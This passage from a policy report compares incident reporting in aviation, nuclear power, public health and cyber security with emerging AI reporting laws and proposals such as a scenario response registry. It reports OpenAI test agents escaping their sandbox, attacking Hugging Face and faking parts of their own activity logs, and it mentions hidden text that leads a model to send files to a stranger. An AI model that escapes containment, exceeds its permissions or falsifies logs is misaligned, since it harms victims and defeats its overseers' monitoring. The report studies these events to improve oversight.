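Under the Saudi requirement, about 5% of countries stopped reporting any cases each year. The fall in reporting was much steeper outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. Countries outside the belt could more plausibly claim to have no cases. Once reporting brought access to vaccine, about 6% more countries reported each year.

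Laxminarayan and colleagues compared these changes with reports of measles, which neither policy affected. The rise in meningitis reporting was still clear, but the earlier fall was smaller and less certain. WHO had also standardised its reporting methods when it began supplying vaccine, which could explain part of the rise. The researchers caution that a study of this kind cannot prove causation. Even so, the vaccine reward is a promising precedent because countries that reported could expect a useful response.

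The evidence that the regulations themselves speed up reporting is weaker. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, examined 347 outbreaks. Half took at least 20 days to discover, and half took at least 32 days to become public. After the current regulations took effect in June 2007, an undiscovered outbreak was about 84% more likely to be discovered at any given time than before, but public announcements did not become significantly faster.

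The improvement in discovery was larger still when Kluberg and colleagues divided the data at June 2005, two years before the regulations took effect. The SARS epidemic of 2003, which inspired the regulations, had already prompted many countries to improve their surveillance, so the regulations may have had little to do with the improvement. The lack of progress on announcements would make sense if countries had become better at finding outbreaks but no more willing to admit to them. *Concealing Disease*, an analysis of outbreaks over the same years, also finds that unwillingness to report, as well as inability, causes delay.

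Practical problems also affect outbreak reporting. For *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 people trained in outbreak investigation. Half said staff shortages had a high impact on reporting, and 71% said the same of training in what to report and how. Interviews with 16 of them also revealed local worries about economic damage and reputation, which arose well before a report could reach WHO. The sample was small, and volunteers may differ from colleagues who did not take part. According to Talwar and colleagues, local delays in reporting COVID-19 held up the global response by several weeks.

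Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in most countries on September 19, 2025, though the United States had rejected them. Each country must now designate a national authority for the regulations, and the text defines a "pandemic emergency", according to PINA, a Pacific news agency. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, says the amendments give WHO no new powers. They aim to improve access to vaccines and treatments, which could encourage countries to report outbreaks, but a country that does so still has little protection against border closures.

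### Cyber security: many readers and few contributors

American companies share warnings about cyberattacks through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, most of which serve a single industry, such as banking or electricity. Each critical industry also has a lead federal agency that brings companies together, such as the Treasury for finance and the Department of Energy for energy. An electricity company that detects an attack therefore already knows whom to call.

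The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "indicators" or "defensive measures" with the government or one another. Indicators are signs of an attack, such as the internet address it comes from, and defensive measures are technical ways of stopping it, such as a rule that blocks the address. Companies that follow the law's requirements are protected from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The law also limits how regulators can use the information companies share, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

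The law expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it again. It first lapsed on September 30, 2025, and was restored on November 12. *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that it lapsed again for several days early in 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked a long extension because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

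These interruptions seem to have had less effect than the companies' lobbying might suggest. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share information about threats, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Companies may have carried on because they expected Congress to restore the protections, so a short lapse does not show what they would do if the law ended permanently.

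Even with legal protection, most participants share little. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (Gillard, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) examines a sharing platform in Luxembourg with 1,908 member organisations. About 75% had never contributed a threat report to the whole community, and ten members had supplied two-thirds of the reports. Some of the others may have shared information in private groups, which the researchers could not observe.

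An organisation that reads warnings without sharing any can protect itself and its customers and leaves the warnings available to others, even though it may look like a free rider. Gillard and colleagues found that the platform's members finished describing threats faster as more organisations took part. Counting contributions can also mislead, and *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) argues for judging the quality of what members share, since one timely warning can be worth more than thousands of old internet addresses.

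The US government's automated exchange shows how fragile such a system can be. It is meant to pass cyber threat indicators between computers in real time and costs about $1 million a month. The table uses figures from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
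|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The total collapsed in 2022 when one federal agency stopped contributing. Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one company, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. If that company left, the total could collapse again. The inspectors asked 135 participants whether the exchange was effective, and only ten replied. Those ten found it useful, but they may have replied because they still used it.

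### Agreeing on responses

Most of these arrangements share information about incidents. The exceptions are narrower, but they come closer to solving the problem in which the hospital group and the developer each waited for the other to act.

| | Who receives warnings | How fast | Protection or reward | Responses agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | NASA, then whoever can fix the hazard | Within 10 days to qualify for immunity | Anonymity and limited immunity | How two aircraft avoid a collision |
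| Nuclear power (US) | INPO's members; local authorities and the NRC in an emergency | 15 minutes to local authorities | Private ratings; good ones reduce premiums | Emergency levels with set actions; shared equipment |
| Public health | WHO, then other governments | 24 hours after assessment | Vaccine for some diseases; little against trade losses | Vaccine supply above a threshold |
| Cyber security (US) | Other companies and the government | Almost at once if automated, but voluntary | Protection from lawsuits | Which agency leads |

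Of the four sectors, American nuclear power has the most complete arrangement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each plant operator to sort emergencies into four levels and to state which instrument readings or events trigger each one. The operator must notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. Those authorities have their own written plans for actions such as sheltering or evacuating residents, and they rehearse with the operator at least every two years. After Fukushima, the industry added depots in Memphis and Phoenix, from which it can send pumps and generators to any American plant within 24 hours.

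County officials and plant managers can therefore find out before an accident what the other side will do. American operators have not had to declare the highest emergency level since these rules took effect, so the evidence that the plans would work comes mainly from exercises and smaller emergencies.

Airliners' collision-avoidance systems coordinate within seconds by exchanging signals, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. This works only if both crews follow the same rule. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend. Their collision-avoidance system then signalled a climb, while the system in an approaching cargo plane signalled a descent. The Russian crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew obeyed their system, so both planes descended and collided, killing 71 people.

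Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar conflict between instructions, but international rules still did not state clearly enough which instruction pilots should follow. The rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system. This requirement is more useful than a warning about conflicting instructions would have been, because each crew needs to know what the other will do.

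In public health, countries know under the vaccine scheme what help they will get once cases pass a threshold. Governments have no comparable agreement on when they will close borders, the response countries fear most. In cyber security, a 2016 presidential directive made the FBI the lead agency for investigating major attacks and the Department of Homeland Security the lead for helping victims. Companies can learn from it which agency they will deal with, but not whether another company will disconnect a shared system. The "defensive measures" that companies exchange are tools for stopping an attack and do not include their plans for responding to one.

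### How far AI resembles these industries

One AI developer's failures can hurt the others to some extent. After Anthropic's models sent forms to government websites, the White House demanded incident reports from every AI company. A disaster could bring much heavier restrictions on all of them. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and did not lose customers by helping another company run its reactor safely. An AI developer could gain some customers from a rival's accident, at least if the public blamed the rival and not the technology. Fukushima also shows that companies can share the consequences of an accident without having the power to correct a careless member.

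There are few enough leading AI developers for something like INPO to be practical. Their engineers could inspect one another's safeguards, with ratings that only chief executives and an insurer would see. Such a scheme would probably need a regulator behind it, as at Peach Bottom, and strict limits on what inspectors could take back to their employers. An AI engineer who learns how a rival trains its models does more commercial damage than an INPO inspector who borrows a good idea for maintaining pumps. The scheme would also do little for the thousands of deployers, who are more like the members of the Luxembourg platform. Anyone designing an AI reporting system for them should probably expect most to read warnings without contributing any.

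Speed is a greater difficulty. INPO's two-year inspection cycle suits a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI developer can rewrite its safety policy several times in a year, as Anthropic did in 2026. Even the five working days that NASA allows for screening reports would be slow for some AI incidents. The main attack on Hugging Face began on Wednesday, July 8. If someone had reported it that day, analysts could have met NASA's target by reading the report on July 15, two days after the attack's peak ended.

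Mengesha argues that AI governance cannot learn by trial and error as these industries did, because potential harms are growing and response times are shrinking. The older industries also built trust over decades, often after disasters, whereas AI companies and governments would need to build it before one. This is a good reason not to wait for an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island. Although trust took decades to build, organisations can set up systems for sharing warnings quickly once they want them. Utilities founded INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island, and NASA opened its reporting system less than a year and a half after the TWA 514 crash.

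Mengesha also expects unclear categories of harm to be an obstacle. A laboratory can confirm cholera, but there is no equivalent test for a model that has partly escaped its developer's control, or for psychological harm that builds up slowly among vulnerable users. Unclear categories matter less for sharing incidents than for agreeing on responses. Pilots can report anything they think unsafe without first categorizing it, and the health regulations, which once covered three named diseases, now use a definition broad enough to include an oil spill. Daniel thinks the existing American definitions of cyber threats could cover much of what AI requires, although he would add distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A trigger that commits a developer to shut down a service needs a much more exact definition, because if it were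 vague, the developer could decide that it had not occurred.

Rivalry between states may be the hardest difference to overcome. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected its radiation. Governments agreed on a convention for early notification that September. A dangerous event inside an AI laboratory may leave no trace that another country could detect, so the government of the country where it happened could conceal it for longer.

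Countries that report outbreaks fear border closures even by governments that are not their rivals. A government that learned of an AI accident abroad might also speed up its own programme, like the rival laboratory in Ding's model. Governments could follow the meningitis scheme and offer something valuable in return for a report, such as help containing the fault. That could make reporting more attractive, but the country offering help would find it hard to promise not to use the report to catch up as well.

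## Reporting laws and information-sharing channels for AI

Governments have begun to give AI developers reporting duties like those of nuclear operators and countries with disease outbreaks. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply with the AI Act. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force also told every AI company to report incidents.

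| Rule | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Whether others learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The state may tell other parts of government, but nobody has to tell other developers or deployers |
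| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of such models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No routine warning to other companies |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious harm; under the Code, serious cyber security breaches too | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No duty to share lessons across the industry |
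| US federal demand of October 2026 | All AI companies | Unauthorised actions by AI models | "Immediate", with no fixed number of days | The federal government | The task force wants the affected organisations and the public to know |

Only the federal demand calls for openness with the affected organisations, and it is the least precise of the four. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. This started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, which ends on February 12, 2027. Emil Michael, an under-secretary of defence, will build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so developers do not know how many days count as the "delayed notification" that officials will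 not tolerate.

### What a report contains

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. The developer does not have to say what it plans to do next. By contrast, developers that have signed the EU's Code must report what they have done or intend to do about an incident, and what they recommend that the authorities do. European officials can therefore learn something about a developer's risk response, but only after an incident and only if the developer has signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused.

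SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must comply with it, and if they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids them to make materially false statements about their compliance. These rules make a published plan somewhat more credible than a promise without legal backing.

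However, the bill's disclosure requirements and penalties are weak. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that promises little can easily comply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. Keeping a popular model running for a few more days could easily be worth more than that.

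SB 53 gives deployers no duty to report, but they can use the state's portal. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services invites both developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents in confidence. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. If the hospital group in the invented case had reported its leaking letters to the office, it would have had no assurance that anyone would read the report.

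Privacy law would probably have required the hospital to report the leak to a different authority. In Europe, organisations generally have 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator about a breach of personal data. The AI Act also has a rule that deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as certain medical and hiring tools, must tell the provider about a serious incident first and then the authorities. The other rules lack this kind of link between deployer and developer, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

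### Changes to the laws

The table shows the California law as Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New York amended its own law in 2026, before any of its duties took effect, to bring it closer to California's.

State laws also face federal opposition. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but that December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, though, and the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services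 can let developers meet a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal standard is at least about as strict. The October demand has no fixed deadline, so it would be hard to compare with California's rule.

### What the federal agencies recommend

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, gives more detail on incidents and covers AI agents in training and testing. The agencies call them "SI agents", after their term "super intelligence". The practices are voluntary but would cover far more events than SB 53 does.

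By the agencies' definition, a control incident happens when an agent does something significant and "uninstructed" that undermines its operator's limits on it, even if this affects nobody outside the company. For example, if an agent got onto the internet without permission, that could count as a control incident even if it did nothing there. A near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. This might include an agent finding an open internet connection and not using it.

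"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. The flaw in the invented case, where hidden text makes a model send files to a stranger, would be a cyber security incident rather than a control incident, because the model would be following an attacker's instructions. Companies already have other procedures for cyber security incidents. The distinction makes sense for engineers because the two problems need different repairs, but the hospital group would need a warning just as quickly in either case. It may also take days to find out whether an agent was following someone's instructions.

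The agencies do not describe control incidents consistently. The NSA (2026) defines them in its press release as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The full definition also includes an escape that stays inside a company's own network, which a company relying on the press release might overlook.

Three of the ten practices recommend that developers coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Developers should also rehearse their reporting and set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them. Such a channel could have helped Hugging Face, which had technical traces of an AI attack but no obvious way to ask every developer whether the traces matched that developer's agents. The practices also recommend criteria for judging an incident's severity, but the agencies list severity scores among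 the areas that still need work. Until the agencies agree on a scale, two companies could rate the same event differently and notify different people.

The guidance also encourages companies to write "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or test offline, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. It recommends that senior executives be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Neither measure would make a company's response more predictable to outsiders unless the company shared the policy with them.

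### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing of the state legislature that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cyber security incident at an AI company reportable. The statute's four definitions show how a break-in by about 700 agents could fall outside it:

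1. **Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that causes death or bodily injury.** The breach injured nobody.
2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** This requires a danger on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the kinds of conduct the law lists, but nobody reported damage on anything like that scale.
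3. **Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
4. **Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring.** This does not require injury, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and must happen outside an evaluation designed to produce it.

The fourth definition leaves more room for argument than the officials' answer suggests. It excludes deception only during an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but according to METR's report on the breach, the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, which OpenAI had presumably not asked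 them to do. METR published this finding 16 days after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about it. A lawyer for the state would still have had to show that the faked logs materially increased catastrophic risk.

The other three definitions exclude the breach by design. According to the Assembly's analysis, late changes to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

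A duty to report the breach itself would have made little difference. OpenAI realised on July 20 that its agents were responsible, so California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. A duty to report earlier warning signs, such as the suspicious activity that OpenAI's security tool flagged on June 27, could have mattered more. A 15-day deadline for reporting that activity would have expired on July 12, four days into the main attack, but a 72-hour deadline would have brought the report in by June 30, eight days before the main attack began. An official would still have had to read the report promptly and persuade OpenAI to halt the test, even though OpenAI's own staff had decided that there was no need to.

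OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the breach. According to GovAI's September 2026 brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, EU rules do not require an independent investigation after such a notification, or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. The AI Office can ask for documents, evaluate a model and, in serious cases, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. But it does not have to use these powers, so a developer that sends a notification cannot tell whether the AI Office will only acknowledge it or will order the model withdrawn.

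The independent investigation that did take place depended on OpenAI's consent. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. Other developers could learn from the investigators' report what the agents did, but much less about why the people in charge of them had continued after the first warnings.

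### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara's brief for GovAI proposes seven changes to the American state laws and the EU rules. Several correspond to specific failures in the summer's incidents.

1. **Make near misses reportable.** This would address the lost time between June 27 and July 8. It would also produce many more reports. Johnson writes that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. An authority that received a thousand reports would need staff like NASA's analysts to find the important ones.
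2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and one of the models behind them was not yet on sale. Rules that apply mainly to released products can miss such cases.
3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** A company could then no longer decide which questions investigators may ask.
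4. **Require more reliable attribution of agents.** If a victim could identify the company behind an agent, it would know whom to call, which Hugging Face did not. An agent that fakes its own logs might also remove a label from its traffic, so attribution would have to rely on something the agent cannot change, such as records at the cloud provider.
5. **Specify which data developers must preserve.** Under such a rule, the developer in the invented case would have copied its activity records before resetting the servers.
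6. **Encourage candid, early reports by piloting safe harbours.** A pilot would show whether protection brings in reports that an authority would not otherwise receive.
7. **Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.** The EU notification led to no such duty.

The first six recommendations would mainly improve information about what went wrong. Under the seventh, others would learn what a developer plans to do about it, but only once the incident is over. Even with all seven in place, the hospital group would not have known on Monday whether the developer was about to switch off document reading, and the developer would not have known what the regulator would do with its report. GovAI's aim is to learn from failures, so this gap reflects the limits of what better reporting can do for coordination more than a defect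 in the brief.

### Voluntary channels

The Frontier Model Forum, which runs the information exchange among six large developers, has no part in mandatory reporting. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, it distinguished three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after the event. Incident response is containing the damage while it is happening, and involves a company's own teams and the affected parties.

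The Forum's exchange belongs to the first of these, and the Hugging Face breach would have fitted it poorly. Its threat category covers attempts to access or manipulate AI models, but in July the models were the attackers. Members could have discussed the breach under "capabilities of concern", which includes advanced hacking skills. However, Hugging Face, which had the best evidence about the attack, was not one of the six companies in the pilot and so had no route into the exchange.

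The Forum also warned against reporting deadlines that leave too little time for thorough analysis. Hasty reports can be wrong. OpenAI, for example, gave two different dates for its first contact with Hugging Face. But a rule can call for a short early notice and a full analysis later. SB 53 lets developers amend their reports, and the EU's Code calls for an initial report within days and a final one after the developer has resolved the incident. A hospital deciding whether to disconnect a system needs the early notice far more than the final analysis.

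A second industry-wide body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is still only a plan. Common standards could help with coordination even if the body never handled incidents. If all developers used the same severity scale and definition of a shutdown, they would interpret one another's messages the same way.

Critics object that such a body would serve the companies that are already ahead. Meeting a standard often costs about the same whatever a company's size. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Large companies also have the staff to attend every meeting, so the standard may end up resembling what they already do. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but asked for a stronger SB 53 in 2026. It may have learned from the breach, or it may now find strict rules easier to meet than its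 smaller rivals would.

Size thresholds can address the part of the objection about cost. SB 53 applies its framework duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Thresholds do not settle who writes the standards. To address that concern, the standards body would have to give votes to deployers, smaller developers and independent researchers, and publish its drafts. A body run only by developers would also have little reason to set a duty that matters mostly to their customers, such as an hour's notice before cutting off access.

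### Legal and commercial barriers

Competition law is the most serious obstacle to sharing planned responses. US law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to withhold products can look like an attempt to reduce supply and raise prices. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The court reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that a private group could not override that decision on the grounds that competition was unsafe.

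The law leaves more room for other kinds of exchange. In 2014, the two federal competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act provides stronger antitrust protection, but only for sharing signs of an attack or technical defences against one, and a plan to delay a release is neither. The act is also close to expiring, and groups representing operators of critical infrastructure argue that AI threats make its renewal urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

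Developers can avoid much of the antitrust risk by publishing their own plans and deciding alone whether to follow them, rather than negotiating a joint pause in private. Companies that want to cooperate more closely can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to their scheme. A legal duty would be safer still, because a company that suspends a feature under a regulator's order has not conspired with anyone. Informal encouragement from officials does not give the same protection, so a customer could still sue developers that paused together at the request of a White House task force.

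Trade secrets are a weaker reason for silence. A hospital needs to know which versions of a model have a flaw, how long the repair will take and whether the developer will cut off access, but not how the developer trained the model. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from their published documents if they describe and justify the omissions and keep the full version for five years. State agencies must also consider trade secrets and public safety before passing on incident reports, and the reports are exempt from public records requests, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. That exemption makes it safer for developers to be candid with the state, but it also keeps deployers from getting the reports through such requests.

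Security is a better reason to delay a warning than to withhold it. Describing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, so a developer may need to warn affected customers first, then other developers and finally the public. A warning can also be useful without the technical details. The developer in the invented case could have told the hospital group and the bank to switch off document reading until further notice, without explaining how the hidden text worked.

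Liability can discourage disclosure even by companies that want to be open. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, but the company revealed its part in it, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then announced an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Another developer's lawyers could take that as a reason not to disclose anything voluntarily. KQED asked in July how often models had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it.

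Staying silent about an incident also carries legal risk, because a company that is found out must defend both the incident and the concealment. Hugging Face had already published an account of the intrusion, so outsiders might eventually have traced it to OpenAI. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident that the company had not yet disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website. SB 53 also makes incidents harder to hide by protecting certain employees who report serious dangers or violations.

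### Safe harbour and accountability

Supporters of safe harbours argue that authorities cannot learn from incidents they never hear about. Critics reply that companies will take less care if reporting a failure reduces the penalty for it. A simple example shows that both can be right.

Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody else has noticed. If it reports the incident, penalties and lawsuits will cost it 10. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that others will find out anyway, and the concealment raises the cost to 30. Silence therefore costs 6 on average, which is less than reporting, so the developer stays silent. The table compares ways of changing that choice.

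| | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | What the developer does | What an incident costs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | Stays silent | 6 |
| Safe harbour halves the cost of reporting | 5 | 6 | Reports | 5 |
| Cost of exposed concealment doubles to 60 | 10 | 12 | Reports | 10 |
| The same, but only 5% of hidden incidents come to light | 10 | 3 | Stays silent | 3 |

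Both the safe harbour and the harsher penalty produce a report, but the safe harbour slightly weakens the developer's incentive to prevent incidents by making them less expensive, while the harsher penalty strengthens it. The penalty works only if hidden incidents are fairly likely to come to light. With a 5% chance of discovery, exposed concealment would have to cost the developer more than 200 before it preferred to report. Authorities that cannot see inside AI companies may therefore have to rely more on safe harbours, at least until better monitoring, preserved records and whistleblowers make discovery more likely. California caps penalties at $1 million, which leaves it little scope for the harsher approach when a report could expose a company to lawsuits worth far more.

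The details of the protection matter as much as its size. An AI safe harbour could protect reports of near misses and leave serious harm to the courts, much as American pilots' immunity does not cover accidents. It could also bar authorities from using a report as evidence but let them use facts they found elsewhere. A patient whose letters had leaked could then still sue the hospital or the developer. The protection could also depend on prompt reporting, so that a company that waited two months would lose it.

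Protecting reports of near misses reduces accountability only slightly, because there are no victims to compensate, and these reports are the most likely to arrive in time to prevent harm. The case for protection weakens as the damage grows. A developer that has caused a large public disaster usually cannot hide it, so a safe harbour would shield it from penalties while giving the authorities little new information.

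In Ding's model, legal protection for public warnings can also lead rivals to speed up. A safe harbour that applied only to confidential reports would largely avoid this, but someone would then have to pass the warnings on to deployers. Protection also applies only in the jurisdiction that grants it. If a developer reported a near miss to California under a state safe harbour, a European regulator or a court in another state could still ask for the same document.

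## Registries of planned responses and crisis exercises

Under the reporting laws, authorities learn about most dangers only after something has gone wrong. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which organisations would record in advance how they would respond to a set of imagined emergencies. The idea comes from the risk registers that industrial companies keep, which list known hazards, their likelihood and severity, and the planned response to each. The registry would also cover failures that nobody has seen yet. The proposal is untested, and Mengesha calls it tentative.

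### How the registry would work

1. **A panel writes the scenarios.** A public authority would run the registry, but an independent panel of technical experts with rotating membership would choose the emergencies and specify the harm each could cause.
2. **Organisations file "if-then" plans.** Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each state the threshold that would make them act, the action they would take, and the resources they had committed to it. All plans would have the same format and a time stamp.
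3. **Reviewers compare the plans.** They would look for gaps and overlaps and suggest improvements.
4. **Access depends on the reader.** Almost anyone could read the scenarios, but only the organisations concerned and the authority could read the plans and the reviewers' analysis.
5. **Drills and real incidents test the plans.** The panel would then update the scenarios.

Organisations with good plans could get lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power, or eligibility for government contracts. Those with poor plans could face more audits and higher capital requirements. An organisation might also post a bond, which it would forfeit if a trigger in its plan occurred and it failed to act.

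A large enough bond would work like the fine in the free-riding version of the four-developer example. But each developer would prefer the others to post bonds while it kept its own feature running, so the reward for posting one would have to exceed the 1 that a developer loses by suspending.

A bond also gives a developer a reason to choose a trigger that will rarely occur, or to delay confirming that the trigger has occurred. Someone other than the developer would need to approve the trigger and decide whether it had occurred.

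Mengesha expects the filings to create common knowledge, but an organisation that files a plan might not know whether the others have read it. The registry could let every organisation see who has read each plan, or the organisations could go through their plans together at a drill.

### A conflict that no single plan reveals

Suppose a developer, a hospital and a regulator file plans for a fault that makes a language model expose patients' letters. The developer plans to notify its customers and the regulator 72 hours after detecting the fault, once it has confirmed the problem and prepared a repair. The hospital needs 24 hours from that notice to bring in staff and switch to manual work. The regulator acts only on two independent reports, so that one mistaken complaint cannot shut down a service, but the hospital reports faults only to the developer.

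Each plan is reasonable, but together they leave the hospital exposed for 96 hours after the developer detects the fault. The regulator receives only the developer's report, so it never acts.

Reviewers who compared the plans could suggest that the developer give notice after 12 hours and that the hospital also report to the regulator. The table assumes that the hospital takes six hours to check its own records before reporting. If the hospital just forwarded the developer's notice, its report would not be independent.

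| Plans | Hospital receives notice | Hospital is working manually | Regulator has two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| As filed | Hour 72 | Hour 96 | Never |
| Earlier notice only | Hour 12 | Hour 36 | Never |
| Second reporting line only | Hour 72 | Hour 96 | Hour 78 |
| Both changes | Hour 12 | Hour 36 | Hour 18 |

Adding the second reporting line would take almost no effort, and the hospital would probably agree to it once someone pointed out the problem. Earlier notice is harder to arrange. Suppose the developer investigates ten suspected faults a year and finds by hour 72 that seven were false alarms. If it gave notice at hour 12, the hospital would receive ten warnings instead of three and might switch to manual work seven times unnecessarily. The hospital could instead start preparing at hour 12 and switch only when the developer confirmed the fault at hour 72. That would avoid the unnecessary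 switches but leave the hospital exposed to real faults for 72 hours instead of 36.

The registry could reveal this choice, but it would not make the developer give early warnings, which mean extra work and embarrassment for the developer and mainly benefit the hospital. The hospital might have to pay for them in its contract, or a regulator might have to require them.

### Objections and Mengesha's replies

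Mengesha accepts that organisations may file detailed plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out. The common format and time stamps are meant to discourage this. They would make it easier to compare a plan with what the organisation did in an emergency, but they would not deter a company that expected to gain more by breaking its plan than it would lose in reputation. Most of Barrett and Dannenberg's players broke visible pledges when the threshold was most uncertain.

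Bonds and audits would protect better against empty filings, but the minimum version that Mengesha thinks could still be useful includes neither. It has only a set of scenarios, willing filers, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency. This version would be the easiest to set up but would offer the least protection against empty promises.

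Even sincere plans can create false confidence if people treat filing them as sufficient preparation. A hospital that reads a promise of 12-hour notice might stop keeping extra staff on call. If the notice then took 72 hours, the hospital would be worse off than if it had never read the promise. Mengesha proposes to keep reviewing and revising the registry. This is convincing if the drills involve the people who would do the work, since a drill at night could reveal that nobody on duty has the authority to send the notice. In *Train as you fight* (2026), Ian West and Keith Gologorsky similarly argue that government agencies need realistic cyber security exercises as well as checklists and response plans.

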